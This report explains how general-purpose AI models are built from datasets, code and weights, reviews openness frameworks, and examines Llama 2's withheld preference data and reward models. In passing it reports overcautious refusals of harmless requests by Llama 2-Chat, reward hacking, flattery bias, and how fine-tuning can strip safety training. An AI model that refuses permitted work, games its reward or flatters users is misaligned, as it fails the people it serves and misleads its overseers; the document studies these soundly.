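# Datasets, code and weights: the parts of a general-purpose AI model and what developers release

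## How datasets, code and weights produce a model

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks, such as summarising text, writing software or producing images, and that companies can build into many products. The European Union's AI Act uses this term; researchers often write "foundation model" to mean much the same thing. Making such a model takes datasets, which hold the examples it learns from, and code, which prepares those examples, runs the training and later runs the finished model. Training produces a large file of numbers, called the weights, and people who talk about downloading "the model" usually mean this file.

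Developers can publish or withhold each of these artifacts separately, and a paper from the 2024 Columbia Convening on Openness and AI divides them further into sub-components. Following one model through its production helps show what an outsider gains or lacks in each case. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example because Ai2 documented the whole process. This section uses the version with 7 billion weights and the chatbot that Ai2 made from it, Olmo 3 7B Instruct.

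### From web pages to tokens

Most of the raw material is text that people wrote for other purposes. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Code extracted the text from each page and removed spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Most of those were exact duplicates, and deleting them left 12.8 billion. Deleting near-duplicates and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number.

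To decide how much of each kind of text to use, Ai2 then sorted the web pages by topic and quality, trained many tiny models on different mixtures, and compared their test results. The final mixture, which also included academic papers, program code and mathematics, came to 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from the web. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, which a program called a tokenizer replaces with a number. Ai2 derived its tokenizer from one of OpenAI's.

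The developer now has the raw crawl, the processing code, the cleaned pool of documents, the final mixture and the tokenizer. Anyone can get the raw pages from Common Crawl, but only the developer has the cleaned pool and the mixture unless it publishes them. Because the filters remove so much, outsiders learn rather little about what the model trained on from hearing that a developer "used Common Crawl".

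### From tokens to base weights

The next ingredient is an architecture, the plan for the network to be trained. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as layers of connected processing nodes, and a weight as the strength of one connection. The architecture fixes how many layers there are, how wide they are and how information passes between them. Olmo 3 7B has 32 layers and follows the transformer design behind most current models. In three out of every four layers, each token can draw only on a window of 4,096 tokens, which reduces the cost of running the model.

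At the start, the weights hold arbitrary values and the network produces gibberish. Training code takes a batch of text from the dataset, has the network predict each next token, compares the predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts all the weights slightly so that the right tokens become more likely. For Olmo 3 7B, training took well over a million rounds of adjustment, with about 4 million tokens in each batch. Any ability the model has with grammar or geography comes from the data, since nobody writes grammatical rules or geographical facts into the code.

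This long first stage is called pre-training. Ai2 next trained the model on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 billion tokens that included many long documents. These stages produce the base weights. A model running on base weights continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*, for example, the model completes the prompt "Language modeling is" as a plausible sentence about text-based applications.

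All this takes a great deal of computation. Ettinger and colleagues report a training speed of 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, the specialised chip that does the arithmetic. At that rate, one pass through 5.93 trillion tokens takes about 214,000 GPU-hours and costs about $430,000 at their price of $2 an hour. For the larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, they report 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, at a cost of about $2.75 million. These figures leave out most of the research that came before. Leading commercial models cost far more. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

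After pre-training, the developer has the training code, the logs, the base weights and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If the developer rented the computers, these files have also passed through a cloud company's machines.

A model's weights fit in a fairly small file. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes, so 7 billion weights take up 14 GB. Hugging Face's guide *Optimizing LLMs for Speed and Memory* gives the rule of thumb that the file size in gigabytes is twice the number of weights in billions. Raschka's guide to running models on limited hardware also gives 14 GB for a model with 7 billion weights.

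Text takes up much more room. Ai2's cleaned web pages filled 36.5 terabytes (TB) for roughly 8 trillion tokens, or about 4.5 TB per trillion. Together AI reported a similar ratio for RedPajama, an older public dataset, at about 5 TB for 1.2 trillion tokens. A dataset of a trillion tokens is therefore about 300 times the size of the 14 GB file. At the same rate, the full mixture for Olmo 3 7B would take up about 27 TB, nearly 2,000 times the size of the file. That would still fit on a few hard drives, so size alone is a poor explanation for withholding a dataset. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions competitive advantage and privacy as reasons developers may have for keeping components back.

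### From base weights to a chatbot

Post-training turns the base weights into a model that behaves like an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which training code adjusts the weights using example prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Later stages use judgements of the model's answers, which involve preference data, reward models or verifiers. Preference data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark showing which is better. A reward model is a separate model, usually trained on preference data, that scores answers during training. A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer is correct, for example by running code against tests, and so provides a reward without a reward model.

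Reinforcement learning uses scores from a reward model or a verifier to adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When the scores come from human preferences, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Verifiers suit mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, then a method that trains directly on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It saved the weights after each stage, so the chatbot has four main files: base, fine-tuned, preference-tuned and final. All four have the same architecture and almost the same size, but the values of the weights differ.

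This stage takes much less computing time than pre-training. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model it took about 9 of the 56 days, including repeated runs to find good settings. It can take more human labour, because people often write the example answers or judge the pairs. The contractors who employ them may then hold copies of the data. Developers normally keep the reward model, if there is one. The chatbot runs without it, so users have little reason to notice that it is missing from a release.

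### Running the weights, and the system around them

Running a model requires inference code as well as weights. The code loads the weights, converts the user's prompt into tokens, passes them through the layers, picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It has to follow the same architecture as the training code, down to details such as the 4,096-token window, or the weights are useless. A few lines of code are enough to run Olmo 3 because Hugging Face's free Transformers library already contains the architecture. Anyone with the weights, the tokenizer, this code and a suitable computer can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

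Most people, however, use a system built on one or more models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access, content processing and links to other applications. Systems may also include filters that block harmful requests or answers, and "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. These parts are separate from the weights, so someone who downloads a model's weights gets any caution the developer trained into them, but not the filters the developer runs on its own servers.

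### Why this differs from ordinary software

A programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into a program that a computer can execute. Compiling often takes only minutes, so anyone who has the source code can produce the program, and can change it by editing the source and compiling again. This is why the open source software movement could concentrate on source code.

Training code resembles source code only superficially, because running it without a dataset yields an untrained network. A person who has the code still needs trillions of tokens and the computing budget described above to produce useful weights. The weights are not a program the way compiled software is. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a common file format for them that contains a short header and raw numerical data, with no executable content. Reading the numbers does not reveal how the model works.

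Yet weights are in one respect easier to modify than compiled software, because training can continue from where it stopped. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on post-training, lists several chains of released checkpoints that show this. Ai2 built its Tülu 3 chatbot from Meta's Llama 3.1 weights, and a Hugging Face team built Zephyr from weights from the French company Mistral. The new developers needed their own fine-tuning data but not the pre-training data. Full fine-tuning requires more memory than running the model because, as Raschka notes, the computer must also store working values for every weight it trains.

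Outsiders can make some changes to a model with only its weights and no training. Hugging Face took a model with 15.5 billion weights, which used 29 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, and rounded each weight to 8 bits and then to 4. Memory use fell to about 15 GB and then 9.5 GB, and the model's answer to a test prompt asking for a small Python function hardly changed. One prompt is weak evidence of quality, and Hugging Face warns in its guide that 4-bit rounding can often change results.

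Özcan and colleagues point out that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training data and code. With only the weights, users also cannot retrain the model with a disputed source left out, or check whether a test question was in the training text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's paper on the previous Olmo generation, argues that released weights are only the final product of a long pipeline, and that researchers need the earlier stages to answer many questions about how a model came to behave as it does. Özcan and colleagues also stress that nobody can recall copies of the weights once people have downloaded them, and that further fine-tuning can remove the safeguards a developer trained in.

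### Open-weight, fully open and API-only models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current example. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about model releases, reported that Moonshot published the model's 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July 2026 as a 1.56 TB download. The file would be 5.6 TB at 2 bytes per weight. It is smaller mainly because Moonshot trained the model to work with weights in a 4-bit format. Almost nothing can be reported about the training data. The documentation from NVIDIA, a chip maker that also offers the model, lists the data's size, collection method and labelling as "undisclosed". The licence requires some large companies that sell access to K3 to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

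A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, comes with its weights, training data and code. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls this combination "open source", though that label has competing formal definitions. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, calls this level of openness uncommon. Some releases include only part of the data, which puts them between open-weight and fully open. Lambert places NVIDIA's Nemotron models in this group.

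An API-only model stays on servers that the developer controls. Users send prompts and receive answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Customers can build products on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, but they cannot inspect its weights or keep a copy if Anthropic withdraws it.

A model can move quickly from one category to another. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July and released the weights ten days later. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the company stopped taking new subscribers within three days of the unveiling because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were out, other companies could serve the model on their own machines, and Willison counted seven providers on the day of release. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, launched GLM-5.4 in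 November 2026 only through its own paid service and promised to publish the weights after "necessary safety hardening".

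## The Columbia Convening's three-part stack

People were already dividing models into datasets, code and weights before the Columbia Convening met. In December 2023 Stella Biderman, the head of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, posted charts showing how open a model was on each of the three. The convening added a list of what each part contains.

On 29 February 2024, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together over 40 people from AI companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society groups. They met to discuss what openness means for AI, according to Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024). Four weeks later, Marda (2024) published a first draft of the list of model parts in *Technical Readout*. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) published the finished version,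 which they call the model's "tech stack", on 17 May in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. The sixteen authors include people from Meta, Ai2, the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source software. All four organisations have a stake in openness, which is relevant to any claims they make about its risks.

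### The three columns

The paper has a diagram with a column for each artifact, and an appendix that explains the sub-components and what wider access to each would allow. The diagram and the appendix differ in a few entries.

The datasets column begins with the pre-training dataset. Researchers with access to it can measure bias and toxicity in the material a model learned from, and some have documented hate speech in Common Crawl this way. The supervised fine-tuning dataset is much smaller and shows how the developer turned a general model into, for example, a coding assistant. The preference dataset shows which answers the developer treated as better, including on style and content moderation.

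Unlike these, the evaluation dataset should have no influence on the weights. It holds the test questions the developer uses to measure the finished model, and access to it lets other people repeat the tests and find gaps in them. The appendix adds the evaluation prompts, which are the exact wording around each test question, such as an instruction to answer as a legal expert. Spacing, punctuation and capital letters can change a language model's score, so two teams that use the same questions with different prompts may not get comparable results.

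The first entry under code is the data-processing code, which consists of the tokenizer, the filters and the programs that delete duplicates. For a model such as Olmo 3, whose developer discarded over 96% of the documents it started with, this code records most of the decisions about which text to train on. The training code comes next and includes the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Other people can use the training code to train a similar model on different data, or to test whether a change of method makes a model memorise less of its training text. The architecture appears separately in the diagram but as part of the training code in the appendix.

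Fine-tuning code makes it cheaper for others to build specialised versions, and safety researchers use it to test new ways of reducing harmful behaviour. Inference code helps developers fit the model into their products. The diagram also has an entry for evaluation code, which runs the tests and scores the answers, though the appendix does not discuss it. The last kind of code is supporting libraries, ready-made packages that programmers load instead of writing everything themselves. Some split training across many GPUs, and others help a company serve a model to many users at once. Most of the examples in the appendix, such as PyTorch and Transformers, are free to download, so a developer that lists them in a release shares very little unless it also publishes its own changes to them.

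The weights column starts with the base weights. With these, people can adapt a model to other languages and tasks, and researchers can examine the network's internal workings. Intermediate checkpoints show how abilities develop during training. To support this kind of study, EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 Pythia models in 2023, with tools for reconstructing the order in which each model had seen its data. Companies build products with post-trained weights, which the paper calls weights for "downstream task adaptation". Outsiders need these weights to test how well a developer's safety training holds up.

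Compressed weights are a smaller version of a model's weights, for instance with each weight rounded to fewer bits. The appendix groups them with adapter weights, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts a model while the original weights stay fixed. Adapters are small enough to share easily, but an adapter is useless without the model it was made for.

Reward model weights do not appear in the diagram's weights column, although the text beside it mentions them. The appendix has a full entry for them, as did Marda's draft. Someone who obtains a reward model can use it to train a different model, or retrain it to reflect other preferences. They can also generate several answers to each prompt, keep those the reward model scores highest, and use them as new training examples.

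No model needs every item on the list. Basdevant and colleagues write that "some models may have reward model's weights or preference dataset, others do not", and that the list must change with the modality, the type of material, such as text, images or sound, that a model takes in and produces. They do not provide lists for other modalities, and they wrote much of the appendix with chatbots in mind. Its definition of a preference dataset, for example, refers to conversation text. The appendix also has no entry for reinforcement learning environments or verifiers, which developers have since come to rely on.

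### Parts, attributes and systems

Basdevant and colleagues class licences, documentation and safeguards as attributes, which can attach to any component. With Kimi K3, for example, the weights are a component, and the licence clause that obliges some large companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot is an attribute of those weights. The distinction is useful because one release can carry several licences, with different terms for the data, the code and the weights. Often nobody has stated the terms. The paper cites research that found over 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified".

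Safeguards are harder to classify. In Marda's draft, guardrails were a fourth artifact beside datasets, code and weights. By May they had become an attribute, on the argument that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, and that a model alone lacks the context to determine this. That argument is sound, but it doesn't cover every safeguard in the appendix. The appendix still lists "aligned weights", which are just post-trained weights, and safeguard models such as Meta's Llama Guard, which checks another model's prompts and answers and has weights of its own. It also lists system prompts, the standing instructions that a company adds to each user's prompt, though a diagram earlier in the paper shows them as part of the product. It seems tidier to treat a safeguard model as a second model with its own datasets, code and weights, and to treat any caution that a developer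 trained into the main model as a property of that model's weights.

The diagram with the system prompts shows the larger system stack, which has a product layer above the model and an infrastructure layer below it. The product layer contains the user interface, output settings and telemetry (records of how people use the product). The infrastructure layer contains chips, storage, drivers and compilers. An open model can therefore be part of a closed product, which may have safeguards or risks that nobody would find by studying the model alone.

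Basdevant and colleagues also describe the parts without ruling on which of them a developer must publish before calling a model open. They do, however, overlay the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades releases, on their diagram. Declining to rule was probably necessary to get so many organisations to agree, and it lets people who disagree about the word "open" use the same list.

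### Listing what a part allows, or ranking the whole release

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had divided models into components differently in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. To support more detailed rules about what developers should publish, they listed the components in a table, with a column on what each one lets a person do.

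Their table shows more clearly than the Columbia appendix how components depend on one another. The entry for trained weights begins "Alone, nothing", but combined with the architecture, the weights let anyone run or fine-tune the model with very little computing power. Training data let a person study what went into the model, but retraining it also requires the architecture and the training code. Withholding inference code achieves little, because other programmers can easily write their own, and it need not match the developer's version.

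The table also includes tacit knowledge, which the Columbia stack leaves out. This is the know-how of experienced engineers, which can be necessary for training an advanced model and which no one can download. The table lists the instructions to the people who judge a model's answers beside reward models, whereas Basdevant and colleagues count them as documentation. The two papers also differ in emphasis on reward models. Seger and colleagues note that these models are hard to use on their own and mainly help people understand how to combine several models, while the Columbia appendix describes them as something other developers could use.

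Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked whole releases instead. The gradient has six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer has access
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, through a website or app that the developer runs
- access through an API
- downloadable, where people can obtain the weights but the developer withholds other components
- fully open, where people can obtain everything

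Outsiders can more easily audit and study systems near the open end of the gradient, but developers have less control over their misuse. The gradient is a good quick guide to this trade-off, and a reader can place most releases on it in a few seconds.

The second level doesn't fit well with the others, because a staged release is a timetable, while the other levels describe what access people have. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, so Solaiman places it on the staged level but notes that it might count as downloadable today. A more serious problem is that a single rank covers many components. Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron models would both count as downloadable, since anyone can download the weights and neither developer publishes everything else. But Moonshot has disclosed almost nothing about K3's training data, whereas NVIDIA publishes part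 of Nemotron's, so someone who wants to know whether Nemotron was trained on a particular book can at least start looking.

Ladders with more levels have the same problem. The seven-level ladder that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 puts Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 on the same level. It also places BLOOM, a multilingual model from a community of over 1,000 researchers, one level below fully open because its licence restricts how people may use it. Solaiman, who considered BLOOM's components and their documentation but not its licence, had given it as an example of a fully open system.

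Solaiman acknowledged that the gradient "does not fully capture the nuance of the many components", and in the same paper sorted components into three overlapping groups: the model itself, the parts that help outsiders analyse its risks, and the parts that help them replicate it. Developers may withhold material for risk analysis, such as training data, because of intellectual property, consent or privacy. Their reasons for withholding material for replication, such as training code and settings, are more likely to be competition, intellectual property and misuse.

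### Questions the stack leaves open

Programmers who come to AI from open source software often ask which part of a model is its source code. Basdevant and colleagues report two answers without choosing between them. Some developers compare training to compiling, which would make the dataset part of the source. Others reply that people can fine-tune a model without the original dataset. Each answer is partly right, because a model's "source code" could mean what people need to understand it or what they need to change it. In ordinary software, the same files serve both purposes. With a model, someone who wants a politer chatbot works on the weights, while someone who wants to know where a false claim came from needs the data.

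The authors are more definite about weights, treating the architecture as software and the learned weights as data. They conclude that a software licence may suit the architecture but be inadequate for the weights. They recommend approved open source licences for code and open content licences for data, and suggest that weights may need licences of their own. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, agree that existing open source licences do not readily apply to AI systems. Even if weights are data, they are not a dataset, and the Columbia stack sensibly gives them their own column.

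The treatment of risk is the weakest part of the framework. The appendix entries explain what "more openness" can enable, but none lists a corresponding risk. Marda acknowledged in the March draft that the examples focus on benefits and that "this does not mean that there are no risks". The May paper discusses risk in a separate appendix on disputed topics. It acknowledges, for instance, how cheaply someone with the weights can undo a model's safety training, and it warns against assuming that weights are always safer for privacy than the data used to train them. But it leaves open how to estimate the marginal risk of releasing a particular element of the stack, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. Mozilla describes its companion brief for policymakers, the *Policy Readout*, as covering the trade-offs of opening different components.

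The other two papers give different answers. Solaiman rates the components for replication, such as training code, as high risk because people can adapt them to harmful ends. Seger and colleagues worry most about weights, since training code without weights is useful only to someone who can pay for the training, and in 2023 they put the computing cost of a leading model at $10 million to $100 million. Their argument is convincing for the largest models, but it weakens with time. By their own figures, training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically possible for $450,000. Code and data that only a few companies can exploit when they are released may be usable by many more people a few years later.

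A second convening, in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, focused on safety. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report that over 45 people took part. It produced a research agenda, a map of safety tools and a survey of filters for harmful content. The map sorts the tools by hazard, such as child abuse material or discrimination, and by stage of work, from fine-tuning data to monitoring after launch. It mostly covers stages after pre-training because it is for people who build products on open models. It also sets aside attacks by skilled and determined adversaries, who are central to Seger and colleagues' case against releasing weights. The map therefore does not fill the gap in the first paper.

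A developer or charity may have good reasons for keeping a dataset private. Developers need data to tune and test models so that they don't produce child abuse material, but the laws on possessing such material make the data difficult to share. The child-safety charity Thorn has a dataset of prompts known to produce such material, and releases the dataset only to people it approves. François and colleagues argue for traceability, the practice in safety-critical industries of documenting every artifact throughout development. A developer could do this for an auditor, who could then inspect a component without it being made public.

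Basdevant and colleagues also leave the question of "what subset of components matter for what kind of use case" for later work. Their appendix and Seger and colleagues' table are enough for a rough answer. To run a model, a person needs the post-trained weights and the architecture, and can write the inference code themselves. To adapt it, they also need some examples. Reproducing a published test score requires the weights, the evaluation dataset, the prompts and the evaluation code. Checking the pre-training data for private or biased material requires only the data. Retraining the model requires almost everything: the processed data, the architecture, the training code, the hyperparameters and a great deal of computing.

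The model stack does not include computing, which people need to use a release. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that publishing a component does not determine who has access to it. For each component, they ask what resources people need, how technically usable it is and what people can do with it. A student can download the weights of Kimi K3, for example, but cannot run them on an ordinary laptop.

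Basdevant and colleagues have published no second version of their paper. Two years after the convening, Mozilla wrote in *A New Framework for Open Source AI* that the harder questions, such as what meaningful openness requires and where the guardrails should sit, were "still very much up for discussion".

### The release inventory

The Columbia stack names the parts of a model but has no standard way to record what happened to each part in a particular release. The case studies that follow use their own release inventory for this. It lists a model's sub-components, adjusted for the type of model, and assigns each sub-component one of five marks.

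| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Anyone can download it and use it for almost any purpose | The base weights of Olmo 3 |
| Released with conditions | People can obtain it, but a licence or an approval process limits who may have it or what they may do with it | The weights of Kimi K3 |
| Described only | The developer has explained what it contains or how it works, but has not published it | A preference dataset for which the developer reports only the number of pairs and the instructions to the judges |
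| Withheld | It exists, and the developer has published neither the thing itself nor a useful account of it | The training data of Kimi K3 |
| Never made | It does not exist, because the developer's method did not call for it | A reward model for the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1 |

Only components get a mark, but their attributes affect which mark they get. A restrictive licence moves a component from the first mark to the second, and good documentation moves one from "withheld" to "described only".

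A part missing from a download may have been withheld or never made, and the two are easy to confuse. Neither Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, nor DeepSeek-R1 comes with a reward model. Meta trained reward models for Llama 2 but did not release them, while DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning without one, using automatic checks on the answers. A researcher could reasonably ask Meta to publish the missing files, but should ask DeepSeek about the checks instead, since no such file exists for R1's reasoning. Deducting a point for every absent part would treat the two companies alike and penalise a developer for choosing a method with fewer parts.

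Outsiders cannot always tell whether to mark a missing component "withheld" or "never made". Every language model has a pre-training dataset, so a developer that does not mention one has withheld it. A preference dataset or reward model may not exist, and often the only evidence is the developer's own account of the training. If that account does not cover the component, either mark is a guess, and the inventory should label it as one.

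## Llama 2: weights released, preference data and reward models withheld

When Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, people could already download several large language models, including BLOOM and Meta's first Llama. None was a good substitute for ChatGPT, because the companies behind chatbot products had put far more work into training on human preferences. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) complained in *Llama 2* that this training was often "not transparent or easily reproducible". Meta published the weights of a chatbot, Llama 2-Chat, and a long account of how it had trained the model, but not the human judgements it had paid for or the reward models it had trained on them.

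### From 2 trillion tokens to 1.4 million comparisons

Meta pre-trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens of "publicly available online data". Touvron and colleagues do not list the sources, but they report that they excluded data from Meta's products and from some sites with a lot of personal information, and that nearly 90% of the documents were in English.

For supervised fine-tuning, Meta started with public collections of prompts and answers but found that many lacked variety and quality. It set aside millions of these examples and paid annotators to write better ones, stopping at 27,540. Meta's researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model could by then often answer as well as the annotators, so they decided to put more of the effort into having people compare answers.

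For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. Some comparisons were about helpfulness and others were about safety. In the safety comparisons, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke a dangerous answer and then chose the safer of the two answers.

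Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. The total was 1,418,091, or about 51 for every example answer. Meta kept collecting them because the chatbot kept changing, and a reward model becomes less accurate when it scores answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta also used about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, including about 166,000 from Anthropic.

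### How the reward models learned to score answers

Each reward model began as a copy of a chat model, so that it had the same information as the model whose responses it would score. Meta replaced the final part of the network, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number as the score.

Annotators had not given scores, only choices, so the training code had to work from pairs. If *c* is the score of the chosen answer and *r* is the score of the rejected one, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

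loss = −log σ(*c* − *r*)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. That value is the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would prefer the chosen answer. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert traces the formula to a method for turning comparisons into scores that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

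Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the probability is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and the training code would correct the scores about four and a half times as strongly. Since only the difference counts, scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same probability and loss as 2.0 and 0.5.

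Meta added a margin, *m*, to make use of the annotators' four levels of preference:

loss = −log σ(*c* − *r* − *m*)

In one version, *m* was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the closest pairs. With a margin of 1, the same scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart even though they are already in the right order. These margins raised the helpfulness model's accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.4% on the clearest pairs and from 62.5% to 63.0% on average. Margins three times as large helped slightly more on the clearest pairs but reduced accuracy on the closest ones.

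Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. Detailed bomb-making instructions, for example, would be helpful to the person who asked for them but unsafe. A single model would have to identify dangerous prompts as well as good answers, and earlier research at Anthropic had found that training for one quality could reduce the other.

The test results support this decision only in part. The safety model agreed with annotators on 64.5% of safety comparisons, only slightly more than the helpfulness model's 62.8%. The gap was wider on helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. Random guessing would score 50%. These averages are low partly because many pairs were nearly equal in quality. Where annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, the safety model agreed with them on 94.3% of safety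 comparisons and the helpfulness model on 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons.

### From scores to a chatbot

At first Meta used the scores only for rejection sampling. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer. Meta also trained the smaller models on the large model's highest-scoring answers. The third version of the chatbot, trained only on answers from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta corrected this by adding the best answers from all the earlier versions to the training data.

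Meta later added a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the model writes one answer to each prompt, the reward model scores the answers, and the training code uses the scores to adjust the model's weights before the next round. One round took about 330 seconds for the largest model, and Meta ran between 200 and 400 rounds.

Meta scored each answer with one of the two reward models. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In tests at this threshold, 89% of the answers that the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all unsafe answers. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could therefore easily be rewarded for being helpful.

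The training code also subtracted a penalty from the reward, which grew as the model's answers differed more from those it gave before PPO. Without such a penalty, a model can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, a problem called reward hacking. Some later developers avoid a separate reward model by training directly on preference pairs, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, or by using verifiers.

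### What the weights reveal about trained-in values

Outsiders can learn a good deal about how Llama 2-Chat behaves from its weights. Because Meta also released the base weights, anyone can give both models the same prompts and see what post-training changed. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful text, 24.6% of the largest base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% of the chatbot's. Users also found the chatbot too cautious. *Llama 2 follow-up*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes it refusing to explain how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to "kill" a process, which means to stop a computer program.

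It's much harder to find out why Llama 2 refuses some harmless requests. The refusals might come from the example answers, from annotators who rejected anything that looked risky, from a reward model that penalized certain words too heavily, or from the rule for combining scores. False refusals became more common in Meta's experiments as it added safety data, which suggests that the amount of that data mattered. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were far more frequent on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

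Meta released the weights of Llama 2's chat model but withheld the safety reward model and the human preference comparisons Meta collected. Researchers therefore can't check whether the reward model scores a refusal above an answer that complies with the same request, or look up which responses annotators chose for similar prompts.

The weights also don't show whose preferences the model learned. Meta tested would-be annotators before hiring them, including on sensitive topics. On one test of 31 questions, they had to agree with Meta's own team on more than 26. Meta also told the people writing example answers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness where the two conflicted. The "human preferences" in Llama 2 are therefore largely those of Meta's staff, as applied by contractors. Outsiders know this only because Meta disclosed how it chose and instructed these workers, which is to its credit.

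Even good documentation leaves what Lambert calls an "unaudited gap". A developer can publish its intended behaviour for a model, and outsiders can test how the model actually behaves, but they cannot check whether the preference data followed the developer's instructions. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that even when a model is open, its creators still have the power to decide which values to build into it.

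### What public preference data and reward models have shown

Anthropic's public dataset, often called HH-RLHF, has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Meta used it to train early reward models while still collecting its own preference data, and kept it in the training mixture afterwards. The final helpfulness reward model matched the choices of Anthropic's annotators on 72.0% of the helpfulness comparisons. This is weak evidence that the two companies' annotators had similar preferences, because Meta had trained the model partly on a sample of the public datasets.

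Other developers' reward models did less well on Meta's data. Touvron and colleagues tested one from the Open Assistant project and another called SteamSHP-XL. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, both were right less than 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, SteamSHP-XL was right only 34.2% of the time, so it usually gave a higher score to the answer that annotators had rejected as more harmful. A developer who used it as the only reward model might have made a chatbot less safe. Meta could run this test only because others had published both the reward model and the comparisons. Outside researchers cannot test Llama 2's reward models in the same way because Meta has not released them.

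Researchers have also found unintended biases in preference data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting and flattery. Another is prefix bias, in which the opening words of an answer have too much influence on its score. Kumar and colleagues studied it in reward models in 2025. Some of these biases come from the annotators and are easy to miss when writing their instructions. They can then pass from the data to the reward model and on to the chatbot. Someone with access only to the chatbot can notice that it flatters people, but can't tell whether annotators rewarded flattery or the reward model learned to favor it from something else.

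Public human preference data are still scarce. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent datasets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Many new teams instead use judgements from another AI model, or a reward model that someone else has published.

### Reasons for withholding, and replies

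Touvron and colleagues do not explain why Meta kept the comparisons and reward models private, but cost is a plausible reason. Lambert first estimated that Meta had paid about $20 million for the preference data, then corrected this to about $8 million, which is roughly $5.60 per comparison. He estimated that the whole project cost $20 million to $45 million. These are an outsider's estimates, but they suggest that the comparisons were a large part of the budget.

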